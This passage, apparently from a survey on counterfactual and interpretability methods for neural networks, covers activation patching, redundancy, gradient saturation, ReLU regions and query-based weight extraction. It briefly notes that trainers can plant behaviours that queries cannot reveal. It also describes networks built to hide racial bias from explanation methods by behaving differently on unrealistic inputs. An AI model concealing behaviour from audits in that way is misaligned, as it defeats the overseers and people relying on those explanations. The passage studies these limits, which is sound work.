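The same approach does detect some effects of gender. Yang and colleagues gave the model Qwen3-32B short biographies of professors and nurses and asked it to name the profession. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the odds the model gave to "professor" by about 40 percent. The model was usually so confident that its answer rarely changed, so the effect was visible mainly in the probabilities.

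Image edits have similar problems. Researchers often use another network to change one attribute of a picture, and *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports that such edits often alter the background or unrelated attributes too. Other edits change too little. If a researcher deletes a patient's race from a medical question but leaves the name, the model may infer race from the name, as *Walk the Talk?* (2025) points out. Replacing the stated race is safer, since the model may then rely on the new value instead of the name.

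If two features always change together, no method can separate their effects, even with more data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. The camera query had a mild version of this problem because the researchers blacked out two areas in a single edit. One area might have raised the score and the other lowered it by a similar amount, and only separate queries could have ruled that out.

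### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Finding one is mathematically the same task as finding the smallest change that flips an output. Wachter and colleagues call one definition of an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which popular methods for the two tasks are equivalent.

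Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they differ in two ways. First, an adversarial example must lead to a wrong answer, while a counterfactual explanation need not. If someone redraws part of a handwritten 6 so that it becomes a 5, the network is right to read it as a 5, and the change shows which stroke the network relies on. If someone scatters dots around a 0 and the network reads that as a 5, it has made a mistake. Second, a counterfactual explanation should be as close as possible to the original input, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough to serve its purpose.

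Freiesleben's loan example shows how little the distinction depends on the network. An applicant gets a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. This is an adversarial example because the applicant hasn't changed and the bank has been fooled. Yet an engineer who made the same edit would learn that the bank's program takes pets into account. Adversarial examples are therefore counterfactual inputs in the wide sense, and they reveal something true about the network. They can still be hard to understand, because a pattern of tiny changes across thousands of pixels may mean nothing to a person. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, think that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent, and that the real difference is whether the changes mean something to people.

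### Claims about the world

"With an income of £45,000 you would have been offered a loan" describes what the lender's program would do if the applicant's income changed and every other answer on the form stayed the same. It doesn't predict what would happen if she actually earned £15,000 more, because she might then have a new job in a different field, which might make the program less likely to offer her a loan.

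Wachter and colleagues state that their explanations require no knowledge of causes in the world. They mention the belief that people born under Capricorn are more trustworthy. If a lender's program had learned a similar association, changing an applicant's birthday would change the decision. That would be a fact about the program, even though star signs don't affect repayment. In another of their examples, a network estimates diabetes risk from features including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. These affect one another in the body, but a researcher can change one in the input and keep the others fixed. The result shows how the network responds, though a doctor shouldn't use it to predict the effect of a treatment.

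### Changes inside the network

An internal intervention changes the network instead of the input, as when Méloux and colleagues swapped activations in their logic networks. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains a widely used version. The researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations help determine which landmark the model is dealing with. Although this procedure uses two inputs, it tests the effect of a change inside the network.

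A counterfactual input also changes activations, but only to values that the network computes from some input. Internal interventions can produce combinations that never occur otherwise. Mueller cites the case of two units whose activations always lie on a circle. Replacing both with their averages puts them at the centre, a point that no input produces.

Researchers now intervene on a network's internals more often than on its inputs. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of the field, earlier researchers altered inputs to study networks' decisions, while current work mostly looks for the internal parts responsible for them. Some tools are used in both kinds of study. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses a scaling path to raise changes inside language models from zero to full strength in 16 steps.

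### Two features that are each enough

Deletion can fail even when an edit changes exactly one thing. Shrikumar and colleagues show this with a network small enough to work out by hand. It computes

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂),

which is the sum of two features, capped at 1. The network needs only one ReLU unit, because the same function can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂). Suppose that *x*₁ stands for a visible lens, *x*₂ for a visible viewfinder and the output for the score for "camera". The original input has both, so it is (1, 1).

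The table compares *f* with two other functions. One uses only the lens, and the other gives a score of 1 to everything.

| Query | Input | min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) | min(1, 2*x*₁) | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the lens | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete the viewfinder | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete both | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Scale both by 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

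Deleting either feature alone leaves the output of *f* at 1. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that neither feature matters, and could not distinguish *f* from a function that always outputs 1. Deleting both features lowers the output to 0, and scaling both to 0.25 lowers it to 0.5, so either test shows that the output depends on the input. But the function that uses only the lens gives the same results as *f* at every point on the scaling path, so scaling doesn't show which feature is responsible.

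Combining the two kinds of edit distinguishes *f* from the function that uses only the lens. At (0.25, 0.25), deleting either feature lowers *f* from 0.5 to 0.25, so both features matter equally. For the lens-only function, deleting the lens gives 0 and deleting the viewfinder changes nothing.

### Mueller's objections

The problem with *f* is an old one in philosophy. On David Lewis's account of causation, an event depends on a cause if it would not have happened without that cause. In a well-known counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If either rock were missing, the bottle would still break, so neither seems to have caused the damage. Mueller argues that counterfactual tests of neural networks have the same problem and systematically miss causes that are each sufficient alone. Mueller is mainly concerned with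 internal parts such as units, but the argument applies equally to features of the input, as *f* shows.

It is less clear how often this happens. Mueller points out that networks contain a lot of redundancy, since engineers can remove many of their weights with little loss in performance. But Mueller also acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had shown that large language models contain simultaneous causes that completely hide each other. Usually the effects of several causes add up, so removing one makes a measurable difference. The same happens in *f* when the features are weaker. At (0.75, 0.75) the output is still 1, but deleting either feature lowers it to 0.75. A feature is completely hidden only if the other can reach the cap alone. Inputs can also be redundant. For example, a medical question may call the patient "a man" and then "he" five times, so deleting any one of these words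 removes almost no information.

In a variant of the story, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption, and researchers have found it in language models, where some attention heads take over when others are disabled. Mueller says that removing one part at a time would find the active part but miss the backup. In the story, removing one rock at a time would miss Suzy's rock too, because the bottle breaks either way. In networks, removing the active part usually still has a visible effect, because the backup only partly makes up for the loss. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, it made up for about 70 percent, which left 30 percent visible.

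Mueller's other main objection is that dependence does not always carry over from one step to the next. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, yet would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, an input feature can affect a unit that affects the output, even though deleting the feature leaves the output unchanged.

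In Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue numbered lists, Mueller found an example of what such tests can leave out. An earlier study had identified a part of the network that promotes the next item in a list, but it had kept only parts with a measurable effect on the output, so nothing earlier in the network seemed to activate this part. When Mueller measured effects on the part itself instead of on the output, a chain of features leading to it appeared. Some detected particular numbers, others sequences of numbers, and others increasing sequences. Varying the inputs and recording only the final output would not have revealed these steps.

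Mueller still recommends counterfactual tests, but with more variety. Researchers can edit several features together, as when deleting both features of *f* revealed what the single deletions had missed. They can also add features as well as remove them. For *f*, adding either the lens or the viewfinder to the empty input (0, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1, so two queries can identify both causes. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about a network's internal parts. When either of two parts is sufficient, restoring them one at a time finds both, while removing them one at a time finds neither. When the network needs both parts, the reverse is true. Researchers don't know in advance which case they face, so they have reason to try both methods.

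The number of possible joint edits grows quickly with the number of features. Two features have four possible combinations of present and absent, 20 features have more than a million, and a photograph has far too many to try. Mueller suggests searching step by step, which may miss some combinations and therefore some causes. Mueller also warns that networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, in which case the missed causes would follow a pattern and bias the results. Joint edits also don't solve the hiker problem, because the experimenter still measures only the final output.

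Sundararajan and colleagues noted that deleting a feature can have a small or a large effect, depending on whether other features can substitute for it or work only in combination with it. That was one of their reasons for adding up gradients along the scaling path instead of deleting features.

### Dimming thirty photographs

Along its scaling path, *f* rises in proportion to α until α reaches 0.5, and then stays at 1. Sundararajan and colleagues tested whether Inception behaves similarly. They dimmed thirty random photographs from ImageNet, the collection used to train the network, from full brightness to black. For each version, they recorded the network's score for the label it had given the original.

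All thirty curves flattened towards the bright end, and most were already flat at a fifth of full brightness, so a typical photograph could lose 80 percent of its brightness with little effect on the score. This saturation helps explain why the gradients at the original camera photograph were so uninformative.

The curves flattened even for photographs whose final scores were well below 1. The raw class scores and the activations in the inner layers flattened too. In the deepest layer the researchers examined, which has 50,176 units, the pattern of activations at anything above 60 percent brightness was almost the same as at full brightness. The network's final step, called softmax, may explain some of the flattening in the final scores, because it turns the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1, and a score close to 1 has almost no room to rise. But it can't explain the flattening in the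 raw scores and inner layers, which the network computes before that step.

A network that had learned to ignore brightness would also produce flat curves like these, so they do not show that Inception's features can substitute for one another as the two features of *f* can. Sundararajan and colleagues expected Inception to handle changes in brightness, since its training photographs presumably included some dark ones. To find out whether particular features are redundant, researchers would need to delete them separately and together, as with *f*.

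Experiments on two other networks support the idea that brightness is part of the explanation. One network used features such as the type of each atom to predict whether a molecule would act on a given biological target. When the researchers scaled these features for 25 active molecules, the score flattened only in the last tenth of the path. They also scaled the first ten words of 20 passages in a language model. Nearly all the curves started near zero, fluctuated in the middle and flattened only near full strength. Saturation occurred in all three networks, but it covered most of the path only for photographs, where scaling corresponds to an ordinary dimming of the light.

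The researchers hypothesized that saturation develops during training. Early on, the output would respond to the important features. Once the network had learned them well, a typical input would lie far from the point where its label would change, so small changes to the input would barely affect the output. They did not test this by following a network through training.

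## Whether the chosen inputs reach all the relevant computation

The second premise is that well-chosen counterfactual inputs activate the parts of the network that matter for the original input. The flat curves for the dimmed photographs give some reason to doubt this, because a path that barely changes the activations may not reach much of the network.

Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that scaling the input gave sensible-looking explanations even for the molecule network, where a half-strength input describes no possible molecule. They speculated that this was because the network is built from ReLUs. Various units activate as the input grows from a suitable baseline, and they thought the path does a "somewhat thorough job" of exploring the events that contribute to the prediction. They expected a similar argument to hold for other operations, such as max pooling, which passes on the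 largest of several activations.

They did not count how many units switch along the path, but a network with one or two units is enough to show how the argument can succeed or fail.

### One unit that scaling reaches and one that it misses

The lens-and-viewfinder function from the previous section, *f* = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), has a single unit. At the original input, (1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit is off and both gradients are zero. On the scaling path the sum is 1 − 2α, so the unit is on until α reaches 0.5. While it is on, the gradient is 1 for each feature, so a few gradients computed at small α show that both features matter.

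These gradients also distinguish *f* from the lens-only function min(1, 2*x*₁), which the outputs along the path could not. At the dim end, the lens-only function's gradients are 2 for the lens and 0 for the viewfinder.

Now add a second unit:

*g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂) + 3 ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.5).

The new unit responds to a lens without a viewfinder. The table gives the sum inside each ReLU, which must be above zero for the unit to be on.

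| Query | Input | Sum in first unit | Sum in added unit | *f* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale both by 0.25 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delete both | (0, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the lens | (0, 1) | 0 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the viewfinder | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The two features are equal everywhere on the scaling path, so the sum in the added unit is always −0.5 and the unit stays off. The outputs and gradients of *g* match those of *f* along the whole path, so no number of queries there could reveal the difference. Deleting the viewfinder raises the sum to 0.5. The weight of 3 turns this into 1.5, and the output rises from 1 to 2.5.

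A similar calculation works for any unit in the first layer when the baseline is zero. If *s* is the weighted sum of the original features and *b* is the bias, the sum at scale α is α*s* + *b*. This changes at a constant rate as α increases, so it can cross zero only once, and only if the unit is on at one end of the path and off at the other. For the first unit of *g*, *b* is 1 and *s* is −2, so the unit switches off at α = 0.5. For the added unit, *s* is 0, so the sum is constant. A first-layer unit that is off for both the black image and the photograph is therefore off for every dimmed copy in between.

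Deeper units can switch more than once, because the activations they receive do not change at a constant rate. Suppose a second-layer unit receives the sum

ReLU(*x*₁) − 2 ReLU(*x*₁ − 0.5) − 0.2.

As *x*₁ rises from 0 to 1, this sum rises above zero at 0.2, peaks at 0.5 and falls below zero at 0.8. The unit is therefore off at both ends of the path and on in the middle. So scaling can also trigger steps that the network uses for neither the baseline nor the original input.

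### Networks in which scaling switches nothing

In a ReLU network whose biases are all zero, no unit switches on or off along the path at any brightness above zero. Multiplying the input by a positive α multiplies every sum in every layer by α, so positive sums stay positive and negative sums stay negative. The gradients of the raw class scores are therefore the same for every dimmed copy, and computing them adds no information to the gradient at the original photograph.

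In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) use this property to add up gradients along the scaling path with less computation. This usually takes about 20 to 300 gradient calculations, but a network without biases needs only one. They made such networks by removing the biases from ordinary designs, and found that this reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two applications they tried. These networks are therefore practical, and they show that the speculation is not true of ReLUs in general.

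Inception's inner activations flatten as the picture gets brighter, whereas in a network without biases they would keep growing in proportion. Whether the scaling path is thorough depends on the biases and on whether the baseline and the original input lie on opposite sides of the units' thresholds, so using ReLUs is not enough to make it thorough.

### How many units switch in real networks

A linear region is a connected set of inputs for which every ReLU in the network stays in the same state. Within a region, the output is a fixed weighted sum of the input features plus a constant. The function *g* has four such regions:

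| First unit | Added unit | Output of *g* |
|---|---|---|
| On | Off | *x*₁ + *x*₂ |
| Off | Off | 1 |
| Off | On | 3*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 0.5 |
| On | On | 4*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 1.5 |

The scaling path passes through only the first two.

For larger networks, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a method for calculating every point at which a line between two inputs enters a new region. The method works through the network layer by layer, dividing the line further at each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested it on three networks that classify small colour pictures, following the path from a black image to each test picture. On average, the path had about 2,600 linear pieces in the smallest network, 3,600 in the next and 14,100 in the largest. This supports part of the speculation, since scaling a picture up from black crossed into new regions thousands of times.

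The number of linear pieces along a path does not show that the path reached most of the units. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that most ReLU units are "stable" in practice, meaning that they stay on or stay off along the whole path, which helps keep the number of pieces manageable. Units that stay on can still be detected because their weights affect every gradient along the path, but units that stay off are missed, and counting the pieces does not show how many of those there are.

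A line also meets only a small fraction of the possible combinations of active units. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that in untrained networks the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of units, while the largest possible number grows exponentially with depth. Their experiments suggest that the number stays far below that maximum after training too.

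Researchers usually take gradients at evenly spaced points along the path, so they skip most of the pieces it passes through. Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the usual approximation with the exact sum of gradients and found average errors of 24 to 45 percent. Excluding a few difficult pictures, they needed an average of between 137 and 269 evenly spaced gradients to bring the error within 5 percent. That is far fewer than the number of pieces, so a sum of gradients can be fairly accurate without including one from every piece.

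An isolated piece may still matter a great deal. In the same paper, Sotoudeh and Thakur examined a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, and varied the distance to an oncoming plane. The exact calculation found a range of distances at which the network advised a strong left turn, although it advised a weak one on either side of that range, and ordinary sampling along the same line missed the range.

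### Which parts have to be reached

The example of *g* shows that which computation a set of queries reaches depends on the kind of edit. Scaling switched the first unit, while deleting one feature only brought it to its threshold. Deleting the viewfinder switched the added unit, which scaling could not do. A different baseline would also have helped, because a path from (1, 0) to (1, 1) switches the added unit off halfway.

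For units in the first layer, deletion has an advantage over scaling. If all the features are positive and a unit comes on for some input in which each feature lies between zero and its original value, then some combination of deletions also switches it on. This is because the unit's sum is largest when every feature with a positive weight keeps its original value and every feature with a negative weight is zero. Someone with the weights can find this combination immediately, but someone who can only query the network may have to search through an enormous number of combinations. The guarantee doesn't extend to deeper units, as the unit that comes on only in the middle of the path shows.

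A researcher who can record activations can check how much of the network the inputs reach by logging which units switch between on and off during the queries and which stay off. This does not require interpreting any of the units. If many units never come on, the researcher can try other kinds of edits to the inputs.

Deciding whether a unit that stays off matters is harder. If the aim is to trigger all the network's workings, the added unit in *g* clearly counts. If the aim is to explain the score of 1 for the original input, (1, 1), the added unit seems safe to ignore, because it outputs zero there and removing it would leave the score unchanged. The same is true of the first unit. If only units that are on for the original input were relevant, neither unit would count, and the explanation would be that *g* contains the constant 1.

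The first unit matters when the input is compared with the baseline, which is an empty input. At the baseline, this unit is on and keeps the output at 0. It switches off as the lens and viewfinder appear, which accounts for the whole rise in output from 0 to 1. The added unit contributes nothing to that rise because it is off both at the baseline and when the lens and viewfinder are both present.

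Other comparisons give other answers. Someone might ask why the score is 1 for this camera but 2.5 for the same camera with the viewfinder hidden. The added unit then explains the whole difference, and the first unit is irrelevant because it outputs zero in both cases. The parts "that matter for the original input" therefore depend on the comparison, and a set of queries can satisfy the second premise for one question but not for another. The scaling path suits the question of why a photograph scores higher than a black image, but it is a poor choice for finding out what would happen if part of the camera were hidden.

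### Recovering weights from outputs

With unlimited queries on any inputs, a researcher could recover the weights of many ReLU networks, apart from two unavoidable ambiguities. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. So does rescaling a unit, for instance by doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights. The function *g* has nine weights and biases, but each of its two units can have any positive scale, so the function determines at most seven independent quantities.

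In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) showed how to recover the rest by looking for each unit's boundary, the set of inputs at which the sum inside its ReLU is zero.

The program first runs queries along a line through the input space. Within a linear region the output changes at a constant rate, so a change in the rate marks a boundary. In *g*, for example, the program might hold the lens at 0.8 and raise the viewfinder from 0. The output falls at a rate of 2 until the viewfinder reaches 0.2, then at a rate of 3 until it reaches 0.3, and then stays level. The program can locate these two boundary points, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.3), by repeatedly narrowing the interval that contains each change.

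It then finds the direction of each boundary by running queries along short lines around these points. The first boundary also passes through (0.79, 0.21), so it is the line *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 1. The second passes through (0.79, 0.29), so it is the line *x*₁ − *x*₂ = 0.5. The coefficients of these equations are the weights and biases of the two units, up to a common multiple. The second equation describes the added unit, which no query on the scaling path could detect.

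With more than two features, a boundary is a surface instead of a line. A first-layer unit's boundary is flat and extends across the whole input space, while a deeper unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. The program therefore extends the flat surface and checks points far away on it. If the boundary is still there, the unit belongs to the first layer, and counting such surfaces gives the number of units in that layer.

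The program uses the bends to calculate the deeper weights. An earlier unit is off on one side of its boundary and sends nothing to the later unit, but on the other side it sends its activation multiplied by the weight that connects them. This changes the direction of the later unit's boundary, and the size of the change gives the weight. The program follows the later unit's boundary until it has crossed the boundary of every unit in the previous layer. These measurements also show which side of each earlier boundary is the "on" side, which can't be determined from the flat surfaces. The program then moves on to the next layer.

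Rolnick and Körding proved that the weights of a fully connected ReLU network of any depth can be determined from its outputs on chosen inputs, up to reordering and rescaling its units. Apart from negligible exceptions, this holds if neighbouring regions have different linear functions and the boundaries of every two connected units cross. If two units' boundaries do not cross, the weight between them may be impossible to determine. For example, if a unit is off whenever an earlier unit is on, the weight between them never affects the output.

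Their experiments covered less than the theorem. They recovered, with high accuracy, the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, though a small fraction of second-layer weights sometimes remained unknown. Some of the networks had been trained to recognise handwritten digits and others to memorise 1,000 random points. The method would fail if noise were added to the outputs, and it does not apply to networks with pooling layers, such as Inception.

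Even someone who knows a network's function perfectly cannot always work out its weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that every fully connected design with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has some settings of the weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. This remains true if those weights change slightly. They also constructed networks in which other weights give the same function, even though no unit can be removed. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reported that there was still no general description of which weights are interchangeable in networks with more than one hidden layer.

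### Larger recoveries since 2025

Cryptographers have since taken up the problem, because companies want to keep their networks' weights secret. Before 2025, methods that used only queries had difficulty recovering weights past the third hidden layer. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) recovered nearly all the useful weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight units each. They assumed the attacker knows the network's layout and receives its raw outputs at high precision.

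For their digit-recognition network, they needed about 300 million queries and less than two hours to recover 99.7 percent of the weights that can affect the output within the range of inputs they searched. Yet about 25 percent of the inputs in that range relied on at least one missing weight. The share of a network's parts that queries have reached can therefore overstate how much of its behaviour they have captured.

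More queries recovered some of the missing weights but not others. The method recovers a weight using inputs that put the receiving unit exactly at its threshold while the sending unit is on. For some weights, the sending unit is off at every input that puts the receiving unit at its threshold, even though both units are on together at other inputs. Liu and colleagues call these weights "unreachable". They still affect the output, so the limitation is in the search method. In a test on the digit network, eight weights were unreachable even though the program was given the correct weights for all earlier layers. Doubling the number of boundary points from 3,000 to 6,000 recovered none of them and raised the share of fully covered inputs by less than one percentage point.

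*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed the need to know the network's layout. Their program guesses that a layer has one unit, then two, then three, and partly carries out the recovery each time. A wrong guess leaves detectable traces in the results. The largest network they describe in detail recognises handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 64 units each. The faster version of their method recovered its layout and its roughly 55,000 weights and biases in 44 minutes, using about eight million queries.

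How much a query reveals depends on what the researcher records as well as on which input they choose. Recovering a network's weights is much harder when a query returns only the predicted label. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) worked on this version of the problem in *Extraction meets Distillation*. Although their program also had access to gradients, activations and some of the true weights, its copies of two image classifiers agreed with the originals on only 56 and 58 percent of labels. Copies of very small networks agreed on about 99 percent or more, but that doesn't mean their weights were right. For instance, adding the same amount to every class's raw score changes no label, so labels alone cannot show whether a copy differs from the original in this way.

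### What wider reach costs

These methods reach far more of a network than a series of dimmed photographs does, partly because their queries range over the whole input space. Rolnick and Körding sampled lines far from the origin, where boundaries are less crowded and easier to tell apart. Liu and colleagues searched feature values from −1,000 to 1,000, a range that includes inputs unlike any picture. A person would learn little by looking at these queries, and none of them concerns a particular photograph.

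Their output is also a set of weights, so the problem of reading weights returns. The 2016 proposal avoids this problem by using a small number of inputs related to one photograph, but some units may never activate on those inputs. Using many more queries would not guarantee finding everything either, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant behaviours in it that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

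## Inputs the network treats as unusual

When a researcher blacks out part of a photograph and Inception's score falls, the hidden pixels may have mattered, or the network may respond badly to any picture with a blacked-out patch, whatever the patch covers. Many edits produce off-distribution inputs, which are unlike the network's training examples. This threatens the third premise, that responses to counterfactual inputs are evidence about how the network treats the original.

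Sundararajan and colleagues met this problem when they tested whether their method, which adds up gradients along the scaling path, identifies important pixels better than gradients at the original photograph. For 150 random photographs, they ranked the pixels by each method and blacked out the top 5,000, a tenth of the picture, in steps of 100. The score fell further when they blacked out the pixels their method had picked. But they warned that pictures with blacked-out pixels are often unnatural, so the score may drop because the network "has never seen anything like it in training".

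Both rankings were tested with black dots, so a general sensitivity to black dots cannot explain the difference. The dots may have formed different patterns, though, and a solid black patch could disturb the network more than the same number of scattered dots. In another test, the researchers used boxes that people had drawn around the objects in 100 photographs. Their method put a larger share of the importance inside the box in 82 of them, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. This comparison used damaged pictures only to select the photographs, keeping those whose score dropped significantly when the box was blacked out.

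The blacked-out camera photograph was also unusual, yet its score rose slightly. Strangeness could easily explain a large fall, but is less likely to explain such a small change, because it would have to cancel the effect of the missing pixels almost exactly.

### Half a carbon atom

A dimmed photograph looks like one taken in poor light, but a scaled-down input to the molecule network doesn't correspond to any molecule. The input describes each atom by a row of numbers, one per chemical element, with a 1 for the atom's own element and 0 for the others. Further numbers record the type of bond between two atoms or the distance between them. Halfway along the scaling path, the input describes half a carbon atom joined to its neighbour by half a bond.

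Sundararajan and colleagues conceded this but argued that the network could still use such inputs. Its operations work on continuous real numbers, so 0.5 is as valid an input as 0 or 1. The scaled values also stay between zero and one, so the researchers did not expect the network to treat them as spurious. They added the speculation about ReLUs examined in the previous section.

The point about real numbers shows only that the network will return an output. It would also return one for random noise, and that output wouldn't be evidence about a molecule. The limited range is a better argument because it rules out extreme values, but it restricts each number separately, not their sum. In the training examples, the numbers for an atom's element always add up to 1, but they add up to 0.5 in the half-strength molecule and 0 at the baseline.

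Suppose carbon and oxygen are the only elements and a network has to output 1 for carbon and 0 for oxygen. If the two inputs are *c* and *o*, one network might compute *c* and another might compute 1 − *o*.

| Input | (*c*, *o*) | Network computing *c* | Network computing 1 − *o* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon atom | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Oxygen atom | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Half a carbon atom | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
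| Baseline | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

The networks *c* and 1 − *o* are both right about every real atom, so training examples give no reason to prefer one over the other. Along the scaling path for carbon, the output of *c* rises from 0 to 1 while the output of 1 − *o* stays at 1. Adding up the gradients along this path therefore gives the carbon feature full credit in *c* and none in 1 − *o*.

The experiments offer this defence some support. When the researchers showed a few chemists the scores for 100 active molecules, the chemists immediately spotted familiar groups of atoms, such as aromatic rings. The researchers also found that, in a related network, five carbon atoms in one molecule had exactly the same score, 0.0043, although they had different neighbours. They traced this to the network having only one convolution layer (a layer that combines information from neighbouring atoms), which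 left it unable to distinguish atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type.

Fractional molecules led to a true discovery about a network. But a network that cannot distinguish two atoms will give them equal scores at any input, however strange, so the discovery does little to show whether 0.0043 was the right score.

### What people expect to learn

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) look for a better argument against off-distribution inputs than the usual one, which is that when confidence falls after an edit, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. They reply that for a given trained network the cause is not ambiguous, because the researcher replaced some features and that changed the prediction. The question of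 what would have happened if training had included such inputs is about a different network.

One argument starts from what readers expect of an explanation. Someone who hears that a word was "important" expects to find out how the network learned to treat that word as evidence. The explanation should therefore depend on the training data and the training algorithm, not on the random initial weights or on technical settings that the designers chose for other reasons.

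Accidental factors have some influence on a network's output even for familiar inputs, but there the training data constrain the result. These factors matter more for unfamiliar inputs because the network has had no data to learn from. An explanation that relies on such outputs therefore tells people something other than what they expected to learn. Hase and colleagues call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

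Their example uses BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classification. Suppose someone trains it to label single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder for a hidden word. Each input has only one word, so the replacement always leaves the placeholder alone. If the network gives "superb" a 0.95 chance of being positive and the placeholder 0.9, the importance of "superb" is 0.05. If the placeholder gets 0.3 instead, the importance is 0.65. The word lists used for training never contain the placeholder, so they do not determine which importance score is right.

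The premise about expectations is the easiest to dispute. Hase and colleagues are describing a typical person who has heard the standard description of these explanations, and they accept that other groups may read them differently. An engineer comparing two training runs might want to know about the accidents that they exclude. Their example is also slightly oversimplified, because BERT's original training on general text included the placeholder.

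### Removing words from sentences

To measure how unfamiliar different edits are, Hase and colleagues trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, on two tasks, with ten random seeds. One task was to judge how two sentences relate, and the other was to judge whether a film review is positive. They then removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random, using five methods. All five methods removed the same words, so the researchers attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar each kind of replacement was.

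The two best methods were the placeholder and a setting that stops the network from attending to the removed words. Replacing each word's list of numbers with zeros was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate than using the placeholder. Sundararajan and colleagues also started the scaling path at zeros when they applied it to text, so that baseline may be a poor choice for models like these.

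Hase and colleagues propose training the network on altered inputs so that it no longer treats them as unusual. Their method, Counterfactual Training, adds to each batch a copy of every example with 50 to 95 percent of its words removed and its label unchanged. This lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It raised accuracy on incomplete text by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement for the removed words then made almost no difference.

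Counterfactual Training also made individual words look less important. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the researchers used random search to find the words whose removal lowered confidence most. Confidence fell by an average of 55.8 points for ordinary networks and 31.6 for those trained with the new method. Hase and colleagues take this as support for their argument, since confidence is easier to push to an extreme with unfamiliar inputs. But a network trained on incomplete text may also have learned to answer from whichever words remain, in which case each word really does matter less.

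The reasoning behind retraining also implies that the retrained network is a different network. Retraining suits a developer who is willing to deploy the new version, but it cannot explain a decision that an existing network has already made.

### A true fact that may not explain anything

In replying to the usual objection, Hase and colleagues make the main point of the contrary view, which is that a network's response to a strange input is still a fact about that network. The network that computes 1 − *o* does output 1 for an empty input. If a camera develops dead pixels or customers submit half-blank forms, engineers need to know how the network responds, so strange inputs are the right ones to test.

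A query can show that the score falls by 0.4 when these pixels turn black. This shows that the network recognised the camera by these pixels in the undamaged photograph only if the black patch removes information and has no other effect. The two element networks differ only on inputs that no atom produces, so a chemist who gives them only real atoms will never see a difference in their outputs, however much their explanations differ.

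People can exploit this gap deliberately. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) describes replacing a network with one that gives the same outputs on realistic inputs and arbitrary outputs elsewhere. Researchers have used this technique to hide biases from many explanation methods, including gradients summed along a path. For example, a lender's network could discriminate by race against real applicants while its outputs for unrealistic applications made race seem irrelevant. Those outputs would accurately reflect how the network treats unrealistic applications without explaining its decisions about real applicants.

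Unrealistic inputs can also mislead by accident. Wäldchen and colleagues reproduce a case in which a program searched for the fewest pixels that would keep a photograph in the class "bird" when all the others were replaced with random values. The edit was meant to isolate a feature already in the photograph, but the chosen pixels formed a bird's head that was not there. Their outline stood out against the random background, and the network responded to it.

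### Realistic replacements and what they cost

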